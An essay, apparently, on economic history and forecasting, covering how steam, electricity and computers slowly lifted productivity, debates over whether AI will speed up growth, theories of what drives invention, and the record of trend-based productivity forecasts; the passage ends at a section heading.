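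The Industrial Revolution was slow in calendar time. Productivity had been growing for about two centuries before 1810, and for much of that time workers saw little benefit. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, the start of what historians call Engels' Pause. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains, but Bouscasse and colleagues blame population growth. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, England's population rose by about 45 per cent between 1750 and 1800, which alone would have cut wages by about 23 per cent if they had responded to population as they did in medieval times. Productivity growth prevented most of that fall.

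Whether the change was foreseeable depends on what the forecaster looked at. If someone in 1810 had known that productivity had grown by 2 per cent a decade since 1600 and expected this to continue, actual productivity in 1860 would have been about 16 per cent above their forecast, a modest error over fifty years. But nobody in 1810 had such data, and a forecaster who did would still have missed the falling importance of land.

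The best economists of the time missed it too. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all thought that limited land ruled out prolonged growth, and in 1817 Ricardo attributed this to the laws of nature. By then, coal supplied about four fifths of the energy used in England and Wales. Their theory had described the old economy well, and a longer record of wages would probably have made them more confident in it. Figures on coal would have been more useful, but only if someone had realised that coal was replacing land as a source of energy.

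## Why major inventions take decades to show in growth figures

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but for the next sixty years steam added almost nothing to the growth of British output per worker. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured steam's effect with growth accounting, a method that divides an economy's growth among its sources. The same method helps explain why electricity and computers also took decades to show up in national figures.

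### A small share of a large economy

A new technology's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by the rate at which it improves or spreads. Crafts's version separates having more machines from having better ones:

contribution = s · k + q · a

Here s is the share of national income earned by the new equipment, k is the growth of that equipment per worker, q is the share of output that comes from supplying the equipment or its services, and a is TFP growth in supplying them.

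Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year both from 1800 to 1830 and from 1870 to 1910. In the earlier period, income from steam engines was about 0.4 per cent of national income, so this growth in horsepower added 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year, to economic growth. By the later period, the share had risen to 2.2 per cent, and the same growth in horsepower added 0.09 points.

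Cheaper steam power added a little more to growth. At 1900 prices, the annual cost of a steam horsepower roughly halved, from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. With about 9.7 million horsepower installed, the saving came to nearly £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

The table gives Crafts's estimates for steam, including railways, and for American computing and telecommunications. The American figures come from work by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

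| Technology and period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing, United States, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computing, United States, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computing, United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

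### Steam

Early steam engines were poor value in most places. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire cotton mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Steam did not catch up with water as a source of power until about 1830, when engines were still only 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock. Costs fell quickly once engineers could build boilers that safely held high-pressure steam. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts steam's greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

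Railways supplied 0.26 of the 0.38 points at steam's peak. The first major line, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened in 1830, so anyone judging steam on its first sixty years would have missed its most valuable use.

Growth accounting could miss benefits that steam brought to other industries. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. The benefits may have been larger after 1850, which would make the delay look even longer.

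A more serious limitation is that the method can't show how Britain would have grown without steam. An input's share of income reflects the value of adding a little more of it, and the economy could lose far more than that share if it had none. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of the coal mines that supplied most of the country's energy. Crafts's figures are therefore good evidence of when steam sped up growth, but much weaker evidence of how much industrial Britain depended on it.

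### Electricity

In 1899, about two decades after the first commercial power stations, electricity lit only 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) suggested that an observer at the time could have seen dynamos everywhere but found no sign of their effect in the productivity statistics.

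A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Factory owners who bought electric motors at first used them to turn sections of the old shafting. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy but left the building and the work much as they were. Later, under unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judged that getting more output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

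Few owners would scrap a working factory to get these advantages. They built new ones in large numbers only in the 1920s, when investment was booming and electricity from regional power companies had become much cheaper. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, after three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year.

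Higher wages also contributed to the faster growth in productivity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use workers more efficiently, however their machines were powered. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, but both electricity and higher wages affected all of them. Better evidence for electricity's role is that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more.

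### Computers

Robert Solow, a pioneer of growth economics, remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics. The gains came later, in a surge that few forecasters foresaw and that lasted from about 1995 to 2004. American output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year during that period, according to Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*.

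Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argued that the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers sooner. Computing already added 0.68 percentage points to American productivity growth in 1974–90, half of the 1.36 total and more than steam added in any period. Part of the gap between computing and steam arises because American statisticians allow more generously for improvements in computers, but Crafts's estimate of this bias is too small to reverse the comparison.

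The delays may be getting shorter. Crafts counts about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers, the delay until 1995 was about 45 years from the first commercial machines or 25 from the first microprocessor, so whether computing was faster than electricity depends on the starting point. Kishtainy is more hopeful and thinks societies have become better at exploiting new technologies.

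### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work also distorts the statistics. Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit of output a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning how the firm operates. Output falls to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. This understates what the firm produced, because statisticians would count a new machine as investment but mostly don't count new routines and retrained staff. The next year the five go back to their jobs, and the new methods let everyone produce 10 per cent more. Output rises to 110 and measured productivity rises by almost 16 per cent, which overstates the improvement.

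Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it climbs. The J-curve is a reason to expect disappointing figures early in the life of an important technology. But firms that spend heavily on a useless technology produce the same dip, so a dip alone is not a sign that a boom will follow.

The amount of growth the J-curve can hide is also limited. If firms permanently kept five workers in every hundred on redesign, measured productivity would be 5 per cent lower but would grow at its normal rate. To hide one percentage point of growth every year for a decade, unmeasured investment would have to keep rising until it took up about a tenth of output. The J-curve could therefore hide a moderate improvement for several years, but hardly growth of 20 or 30 per cent a year.

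### Two readings of steady growth

American income per person has kept to its trend of about 2 per cent growth a year. The delay before inventions affect growth can't explain this steadiness, because electricity and cars have had a century to show their full effect, and computers have had several decades. The steady trend is the best historical evidence against expecting AI to raise the growth rate.

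On one reading, growth would have slowed without new technologies, and each arrived in time to replace the fading contribution of the last. The American productivity figures behind Crafts's table fit this well. Everything other than computing added about two thirds of a percentage point a year to productivity growth throughout (0.68 in 1974–90, 0.67 in 1991–95 and 0.64 in 1996–2001). Simply subtracting computing's part overstates how much growth would have been lost without it, because firms would have invested in something else. Still, a technology can be responsible for most of an economy's growth without lifting growth above its usual pace. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested that AI might similarly keep growth on trend in an economy that would otherwise shrink.

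Fast growth also doesn't always coincide with famous inventions. Krugman (2026) points out in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that radical new technologies did not drive the productivity boom after the Second World War.

The other explanation is that earlier technologies left growth steady because none could replace human thought. Engines and motors replaced muscle, and computers replaced calculation and filing, but people still had to do the rest of the work and come up with the next improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI is the first technology to emulate thinking instead of assisting it. When a reader made a similar point on Hanson's blog, the reply was that every earlier automation boom had also come with promises of cheap substitutes for human brains.

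Both readings predict steady growth up to now, so the American figures can't show which is right. The figures also provide less evidence than 150 years of data might suggest, because only three or four general-purpose technologies in that time might have raised the long-run growth rate. Those cases are enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to be different, but whether they are right depends on what AI can do.

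### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will follow the older pattern. They set it out in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and restate it in a guide in their newsletter of the same name. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the timescale as decades.

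Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers improve what AI can do, companies turn that ability into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, and a better model mostly speeds up the early ones. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the costs of not modernising are enormous. Because the later stages limit the pace, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

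Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns what counts as adoption. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* recounts that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a chatbot is easy, and that two months is too short for people to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

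They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to one on any given day. But they say use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. This partly weakens their case, because a change to the product almost immediately overcame the habit that had held people back.

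The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply argues that AI spreads unusually easily because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. They already own the phones and computers they need, and many don't wait for their employer's permission. The reply cites surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group also expects the pace to depend mostly on the boldest adopters, above all the AI companies themselves, and less on cautious hospitals and courts.

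These surveys show that AI reaches workers quickly, but not that it has changed how their organisations run. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still sees patients one at a time in the same clinic. This resembles group drive, in which a new motor turned the old shafts. Work has changed more in software development. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that engineers at some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code.

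The AI Futures Project adds that AI could help with its own adoption, by giving firms "intellectual and bureaucratic assistance" in redesigning factories and dealing with regulations. No earlier general-purpose technology could do this. If AI becomes good at such work, the delays for steam and electricity will be a poor guide to how long AI's adoption takes. Even then, someone has to build the new factories, and legislatures and courts have to agree to new rules. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access to AI has probably sped up diffusion slightly, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

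### What the productivity figures show so far

American productivity figures published in 2026 are largely inconclusive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of annual growth in output per hour over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. That is faster than the rate of about 1.5 per cent in the 2010s, but well below the rate during the boom of 1995–2004.

Estimates of productivity growth for a single year vary so much that AI's contribution could easily be smaller than the gap between them. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reprints official figures showing that output per hour was 2.8 per cent higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, and that it also grew at an annual rate of 2.8 per cent in the fourth quarter. Frey, writing in May, puts the quarter's growth at 1.8 per cent. He prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco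 that adjusts for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. On that measure, productivity rose by 0.2 per cent over the year.

Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did, because people have to check its work. In one large study of customer support, where answers were easy to judge, an AI assistant raised staff productivity by about 14 per cent. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about programming today. But people still have to spend time checking AI's work when someone is accountable for mistakes.

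Growth accounting gives a rough idea of what AI would have to do to show up clearly in growth figures. One study estimated that AI was involved in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours in 2024 and had raised labour productivity by about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. This implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. If AI spread to 40 per cent of work hours and the gain per hour stayed the same, productivity would rise by 10 per cent. Over ten years, that would add about one percentage point a year to growth, less than computing contributed at its peak. Faster growth would require quicker adoption or a much larger gain per hour, such as from AI doing whole jobs unsupervised.

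## Whether economic conditions bring about technological breakthroughs

Steam power, electricity and computers took decades to affect growth figures after they were invented, so those figures are unlikely to help predict inventions that nobody has made yet. Hanson argues that breakthroughs cause the jumps in growth, and that the earlier economy shows no sign that a breakthrough is coming.

Many economic historians think economic conditions also cause technological breakthroughs. In their accounts, wages, prices and the size of markets explain why inventors built certain machines and why they did so in Britain. That would help explain breakthroughs, though it might not make their timing any easier to predict.

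### Technology from outside the economy

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, investment alone can't keep raising income per person, because each additional machine per worker adds less to output than the one before. Only better technology can do that indefinitely, and the model treats technology as exogenous, meaning that it doesn't explain where improvements come from.

This is a simplifying assumption, not a finding about inventors. It also doesn't imply that technology is unpredictable, since such models usually assume a constant rate of improvement, which would be very easy to forecast.

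In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg doubted the assumption that technological change comes from outside the economy. He cited surveys in which companies spent around 80 per cent of their research and development budgets on improving existing products. Those products are already part of the economy, so most research can hardly come from outside it.

Mokyr distinguished between two kinds of invention, which allows both views to be partly right. Microinventions, such as the telephone and the light bulb, responded to the routine forces of research and development, according to Reason's *Beyond the Margin*. Macroinventions, such as the printing press, owed more to individual insight and luck, and Mokyr saw no regular link between them and prices or demand. If he is right, economics could explain four fifths of all research without explaining the most important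 inventions.

But Mokyr doesn't attribute the whole Industrial Revolution to luck. It happened in Belgium and New England as well as in Britain, and it spread to northern but not southern Italy, and to Japan and Korea but not China. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Theories About Engineering's *Technology Creativity as the Lever of Economic Progress* gives his explanation for why the breakthroughs did not come 150 years earlier. The problems were hard, and solving them took people of unusual ability and daring, some luck, and a large body of engineers and technicians to support them.

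Crafts suggested in 1977 that Britain's lead could be largely due to chance, though Mokyr says he was partly joking. Even if Britain and France had been equally likely to industrialise first, one of them would have come first, and historians would have looked for its special advantage. Economic conditions may still have mattered, by making an industrial revolution likely somewhere in Europe without determining where or in which decade.

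### What Popper's argument rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument that seems to rule out forecasting breakthroughs. He aimed it at Marxism and other theories meant to predict the course of history. According to the summary in Mises Wire, an online magazine of free-market economics, the growth of knowledge influences human history, and nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

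Few would dispute that knowledge influences history, especially economic growth. The content of future knowledge can't be predicted, because anyone who could describe next year's discovery in full would already have made it. But forecasters often need much less than that. In *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Scherer (1982) identified 15,112 patents issued to 443 large American companies over ten months. Anyone could have forecast a roughly similar number for the next ten months without knowing what any of those patents would cover.

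A forecaster can also say what a breakthrough would do without knowing how it would work. Someone might estimate a 1 per cent chance each year that a battery holding ten times as much charge will be invented, and the estimate could be reasonable even though nobody can yet design the battery. Popper accepted that his argument leaves economists free to predict what will happen under given conditions. The argument rules out predicting the course of history in detail, but it still allows forecasters to estimate rates and probabilities.

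Another of Popper's arguments makes it even harder to assign a probability to a breakthrough. The blog Farnam Street quotes his remark that watching one caterpillar develop, however carefully, won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. We know that caterpillars become butterflies because people have watched many of them. The rate of patents is easy to estimate because there are thousands of them, but at most two or three breakthroughs have changed the growth rate of the world economy. A probability for the next one therefore has to come mainly from something other than counting past cases, such as a judgement of how close the technology is.

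### Inventors who misjudged their inventions

Even after an invention exists, its economic effects can be hard to foresee. Rosenberg collected cases in which the people closest to a new technology misjudged its uses. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages between two points, such as ships, and did not think of broadcasting. Western Union turned down a chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. The New York Times reported the transistor in a small item on an inside page, suggesting it might improve hearing aids.

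The laser is perhaps the best example. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first saw no point in patenting it, because light had never mattered to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. In 1988, the first cable to use lasers and optical fibre carried 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million.

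The lawyers' judgment was reasonable, because lasers were of little use to a telephone company until someone made much better glass fibres, and in the early 1960s nobody had. Rosenberg makes the same defence of Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, who saw no large market for computers. The first electronic computer had 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes and filled a huge room. There was little market for machines like that, and Watson failed to foresee how much they would improve.

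Rosenberg admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and he chose the cases for their importance. A list of inventions that became very important will include many that people once underrated and leave out most of those they overrated, so it can't show how often early judgements are wrong or in which direction. Some people also judged correctly. David Sarnoff, later head of the radio company RCA, foresaw that radio would bring music and news into every household. To benefit from his foresight, an investor would have had to know that he was a better guide than Marconi.

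### Do inventions follow demand?

In the 1950s and 1960s, the economist Jacob Schmookler tried to show that demand strongly influences what people invent. He assumed that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible, so inventors work on whatever is profitable. A bigger market offers larger rewards and brings more people into contact with the problems that need solving.

Schmookler compared patents with investment in up to 23 American industries between 1936 and 1950. For each industry, he counted patents on equipment it would use, regardless of who invented it. According to Scherer's summary, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the differences in patents, and twice the investment went with about twice as many patents.

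Scherer repeated the test on 245 manufacturing industries and found a weaker relationship. Investment accounted for 54 per cent of the differences between industries in equipment patents, and twice the investment was associated with only about 60 per cent more patents. Demand accounted for less than 20 per cent of the differences in patents on industrial materials.

Scherer also sorted the patents by the industry that produced them, and found that an industry's sales explained only 24 per cent of the differences in patent numbers. Allowing for the kind of technology each industry worked with, such as electronics, organic chemicals or older trades like sugar refining, raised the figure to 81 per cent. Existing knowledge strongly influences who can make inventions, although demand seems to influence where they are used.

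The direction of causation is less certain than these figures suggest, since a promising invention can also attract investment. Schmookler found that patent applications most closely matched investment from two years earlier, which suggests that demand came first, but Scherer found no such delay.

Both studies counted patents, which is the larger problem when it comes to breakthroughs, because a count gives James Watt's steam engine no more weight than a slightly better valve. If most patents protect improvements, the studies mainly show that microinventions follow demand, which Mokyr already accepts.

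Other studies had asked companies how particular innovations came about, and concluded that market demand had caused them. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, objected that such studies stretched the word "demand" to cover almost any human need. People wanted to cure infections for thousands of years before anyone had antibiotics, so the need can't explain when antibiotics were invented. And because every commercially successful invention has buyers by definition, a study of successes will always find demand behind them. Mowery and Rosenberg thought that demand matters, but that an invention also needs a technical opportunity.

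### Dear labour and the spinning jenny

The economic historian Robert Allen has a more specific theory that does cover famous inventions. He thinks the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain because labour there was expensive while coal and capital were cheap. His main example is the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin several threads at once. James Hargreaves invented it in Lancashire in the mid-1760s.

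Suppose a spinning machine costs 200 pence a year to own and saves 50 days of work. In a country where spinners earn 6 pence a day, it saves 300 pence and its owner gains 100. In a country where they earn 3 pence, it saves only 150 and its owner loses 50. An inventor in the second country may be just as clever, but has no reason to spend years perfecting a machine that nobody will buy. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Allen (2009) concluded that the spinning jenny was profitable in Britain but not in France or India, so it was worth developing only in Britain.

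*The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* (Allen, 2013) reports that English wages were high by international standards. Between 1700 and 1760, a building labourer in London earned about three times what it cost to keep a family at bare subsistence, while one in northern Italy earned just enough. In the 1780s, a woman spinning for a full day earned about a third more in England than in France, after adjusting for prices. Allen attributes the timing of the invention of spinning machines to a rise in women's wages around 1700, which made the machines much more profitable.

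In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider tested this against what spinners actually earned, using more than 2,500 observations from account books, workhouses, spinning schools and other sources. Allen had assumed that a good full-time spinner produced a pound of yarn and earned 8 pence a day. Humphries and Schneider estimated that spinners produced less than half a pound a day, and the vast majority of the wages they calculated were only 3 to 4 pence. Money wages rose by about 0.3 per cent a year over the whole period, with no large increase before the jenny.

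Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that most of these women worked part-time. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time, and 40 per cent of 8 pence is 3.2 pence, close to their figure. He added that pupils in spinning schools and women on poor relief were bound to be slow. He also checked his assumption that spinning a pound of cotton by hand took one day. An American government study of 1899, which compared hand and machine methods, gave 1.15 days.

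The two sides largely agree on what spinners earned after 1730, but disagree about how long they worked for it. Humphries and Schneider answered in *Losing the Thread* that the hours hardly matter. Merchants paid by the pound, so those who wanted cheaper yarn would not care whether a pound took one day or two. Piece rates had fallen slowly relative to the cost of living. Humphries and Schneider also pointed out that Allen had dropped an earlier estimate of 12 pence a day for the early 1770s, which had made wages appear to peak just as the spinning inventions arrived.

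The point about piece rates is a good one, and it weakens Allen's explanation of when spinning was mechanized more than his explanation of where. It isn't quite decisive, because merchants would have compared piece rates with the price of a machine, not the price of bread, and piece rates rose moderately in money terms. His explanation of the place depends on whether yarn cost more to spin in England than in France, and nobody has yet compared English piece rates with what merchants actually paid French spinners.

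The economists Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese criticized the comparison between countries in another way. They noticed that Allen's first model assumed that a woman with a jenny would make the same amount of yarn in less time. If she instead worked as long as before and sold more yarn, the jenny was profitable in France too. Allen accepted that this was more realistic and changed the model. Once he included the work of preparing and winding the extra yarn, the jenny was again profitable only in England.

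Stephenson (2019), in *Mistaken wages*, argues that English workers earned no more than others in Europe. She found that the London figures record what building contractors charged their customers rather than what workers were paid, which may have been up to 30 per cent less. Allen calculates from her evidence that the gap was only about 8 per cent for craftsmen and 17 per cent for labourers. He also points out that the share of wheat in English bread rose from 20 per cent in 1688 to 62.5 per cent in 1764, which is hard to explain if most families were as poor as those elsewhere in Europe.

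Evidence from other periods is mixed. *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution* finds that between 1700 and 1914 Britain responded to changes in relative prices largely by adopting labour-saving technology. Broadstreet's *Where have all the workers gone* describes a similar response when hundreds of thousands of men left to fight France in the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars. But Scherer found that American industries with faster wage growth between 1968 and 1973 did not attract more inventions. The case that high wages encourage the adoption of machines is stronger than the case that they encourage invention.

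### Skill and low wages

Within England, industry grew where labour was cheap. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) compared the country's 41 counties in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*. They measured mechanical skill by the share of older men in the 1851 census who worked as mechanics and toolmakers, most of whom would have started as apprentices in the late 1790s. Mechanical skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70 per cent of the variation in textile employment in 1831.

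A county with 10 per cent more of these skilled men had about 21 per cent more of its male workers in textiles, while a county with wages 10 per cent higher had over 40 per cent fewer. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal barely predicted textile employment. Because the mills might have attracted the skilled men rather than the reverse, Kelly and colleagues repeated the test using the cost of a watchmaker's apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before most of the mills existed, and got much the same result.

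Some of this evidence is consistent with Allen's theory. A mill owner in a high-wage country could still choose the county with the lowest wages, and on Allen's figures even labourers in the low-wage north of England earned about 50 per cent more than bare subsistence in the early eighteenth century, when Italians earned no more than subsistence. The 1831 employment figures also show where the industry had settled decades after the main inventions. But Hargreaves himself worked in the low-wage north. Kelly and colleagues add that English labourers were more productive than French ones, so their labour cost no more per unit of output.

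They accept that any competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, but later machines needed metalworkers and clockmakers. Watt complained that the main obstacle to putting up steam engines was "always smith-work". In France, Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool holder around 1750, forty years before inventors in Britain and America did. A man called Senot also made a screw-cutting lathe there a few years before Henry Maudslay did in England, but neither machine led to anything in France.

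Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2024), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, conclude from patents in the two countries that British inventors had easier access to existing knowledge, and that the difference was enough to affect growth. Skill and access to knowledge are economic conditions in a broad sense, but neither appears in figures for output or income.

### When several people invent the same thing

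The French lathes are among many inventions that several people made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas counted 148 such inventions and discoveries. Bell and his rival Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each developed a jet engine in the 1930s.

When people independently make the same invention at nearly the same time, it is evidence that inventions do not happen purely by accident. Suppose an invention has a constant 1 per cent chance of occurring each year. After the first inventor succeeds, the chance that someone unaware of it will do the same within two years is only about 2 per cent. If near-simultaneous inventions are common, the yearly chance must often have risen far above 1 per cent by the time of the first success, presumably because the necessary knowledge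 and parts had become available to many people.

The list doesn't show how common near-ties are, because Ogburn and Thomas searched for them and didn't count inventions made by only one person. It also doesn't show which shared conditions led to the near-ties. Bell and Gray both knew the telegraph industry and wanted to send more messages down each wire, so demand played a part, but they also relied on decades of research into electricity. The American economy was in a long slump at the time, so national output gave no reason to expect a telephone, though someone studying the telegraph could perhaps have guessed that one was near.

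### How long a likely breakthrough can take

Economic conditions can be a powerful cause of breakthroughs and still be a poor guide to when one will come. Suppose that higher wages, better skills and larger markets raise the chance of some breakthrough from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent a year. The chance that it has not happened after t years is then 0.99^t, so the median wait is 69 years, down from almost 700. But there is a one-in-twenty chance that the breakthrough comes within about 5 years, and the same chance that it takes more than about 300.

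| Chance per year | Median wait | 90 per cent range | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none in 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | about 50 to 3,000 years | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 69 years | about 5 to 300 years | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 14 years | about 1 to 58 years | 0.60 | 0.0005 |

A decade without a breakthrough is therefore likely whether the yearly chance is 0.1 or 1 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally probable should still give the higher one a probability of about 48 per cent after ten years without a breakthrough, and about 20 per cent after 150. A long record without breakthroughs is evidence against a high yearly chance if that chance stayed the same throughout, but it is much weaker evidence if conditions changed near the end.

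Allen's history of the jenny fits this pattern. If spinning machines became profitable around 1700 and Hargreaves built the jenny about 65 years later, the delay is close to the median for a 1 per cent yearly chance. But as in Popper's caterpillar example, one case isn't enough to establish the rate. By the same standard as the 90 per cent range above, a 65-year wait is compatible with any yearly chance from just under 0.1 to about 4.5 per cent.

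Forecasters can predict a breakthrough much better when it depends on something they can measure. Suppose a device becomes practical once the price of a component falls to a thousandth of its present level, and the price halves every two years. Ten halvings divide the price by 1,024, so the device should become practical in about 20 years. If the halving time could be anything from 18 months to three years, the range is 15 to 30 years, which is far narrower than 5 to 300 years. Forecasters can see the breakthrough coming from the component's price, even though national output may stay on trend throughout.

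Optical fibre came close to this. In 1966 the engineers Charles Kao and George Hockham calculated how clear glass would have to be for fibres to carry telephone calls, and in 1970 the glass company Corning made glass that clear. People who followed the clarity of glass knew that a major change was possible well before it reached the economy. Yet Rosenberg found that an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published in 1981, didn't discuss the new fibre technology.

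A measurable requirement helps only if people get the figure right. In 1940, a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences considered whether gas turbines could power aircraft. It looked at the right quantity, weight per horsepower, but concluded that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one for ordinary aircraft engines. Within a year, the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

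## How well past trends have predicted growth and technology

Forecasters usually project productivity by extending its recent growth. The US Congressional Budget Office does this for total factor productivity (TFP) ten years ahead. Its projection peaked at 1.5 per cent a year in August 2006, shortly before the financial crisis. TFP grew by less than 0.5 per cent a year through the crisis and its aftermath.

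### Productivity forecasts since the 1960s

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Trend TFP Growth in the United States*, tested whether a more careful reading of past figures would have done better. They took quarterly data on American businesses from 1947 to 2016 and treated growth in each quarter as a trend plus noise:

growth(t) = trend(t) + noise(t)

trend(t) = trend(t − 1) + shock(t)

Each quarter a random shock moves the trend up or down a little, so the best forecast of the trend is its latest estimated value. The noise in quarterly growth is much larger than these shocks. Growth averaged 1.26 per cent at an annual rate but ranged from −8.4 to 16.9 per cent. Crafts and Mills separated the trend from the noise with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate as each new figure arrives and adjusts it less when the figures are noisier.

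At each date they estimated the trend using only the previous 20 or 25 years, as a forecaster at the time might have done. They then compared this trend with average growth over the next ten years, adjusted for how fully firms were using their workers and machines.

| Start of the ten years | Forecast TFP growth per year | Actual TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | about 2% | about 0.5% |
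| Mid-1990s | about 0.5% | about 2% |
| Mid-2000s | about 1.2% | below 0.5% |

The forecasts missed every major change of the period: the slowdown of the 1970s, the computer boom of the 1990s and the slowdown that followed. In the mid-1990s, a forecaster would have come closer by guessing the average since 1947 rather than relying on recent years.

Some error was unavoidable. Quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 3.46 percentage points, so a ten-year average would typically differ from even an unchanging trend by about half a point (3.46 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.55). Misses of 1.5 points are nearly three times as large, which suggests that the trend moved. A standard statistical test on the full data shows a single break in the spring of 1973, with growth of 2.09 per cent before it and 0.76 per cent after. Nobody could have run that test in 1973, because it relies on data from the years that followed.

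Experts who looked at the technology instead of the figures did no better. In 1939 the economist Alvin Hansen argued that a full recovery from the Depression needed great new industries, and that none were available. Yet American total factor productivity grew faster from the 1930s through the 1960s than at any other time. In January 2000 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested that the country might be seeing a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation, but the boom ended within a few years.

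An economy that falls below its trend doesn't always return to it. American income returned to its earlier trend after the Great Depression. But in 2016 the country's output was still well below the level projected from its trend before the 2007–09 recession, according to *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016).

These errors are large compared with normal TFP growth but small compared with the growth rates people now debate for AI. An error of 1.5 points a year for a decade puts output about 16 per cent away from the forecast, whereas ten years of 30 per cent growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold. Over the fifty years that Crafts and Mills studied, ten-year averages of TFP growth stayed between 0.4 and 2.0 per cent, so a forecast of that whole range would have been right every time. The record is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of steady growth, but it contains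 no explosive growth that forecasters could have missed.

### Forecasts from theory

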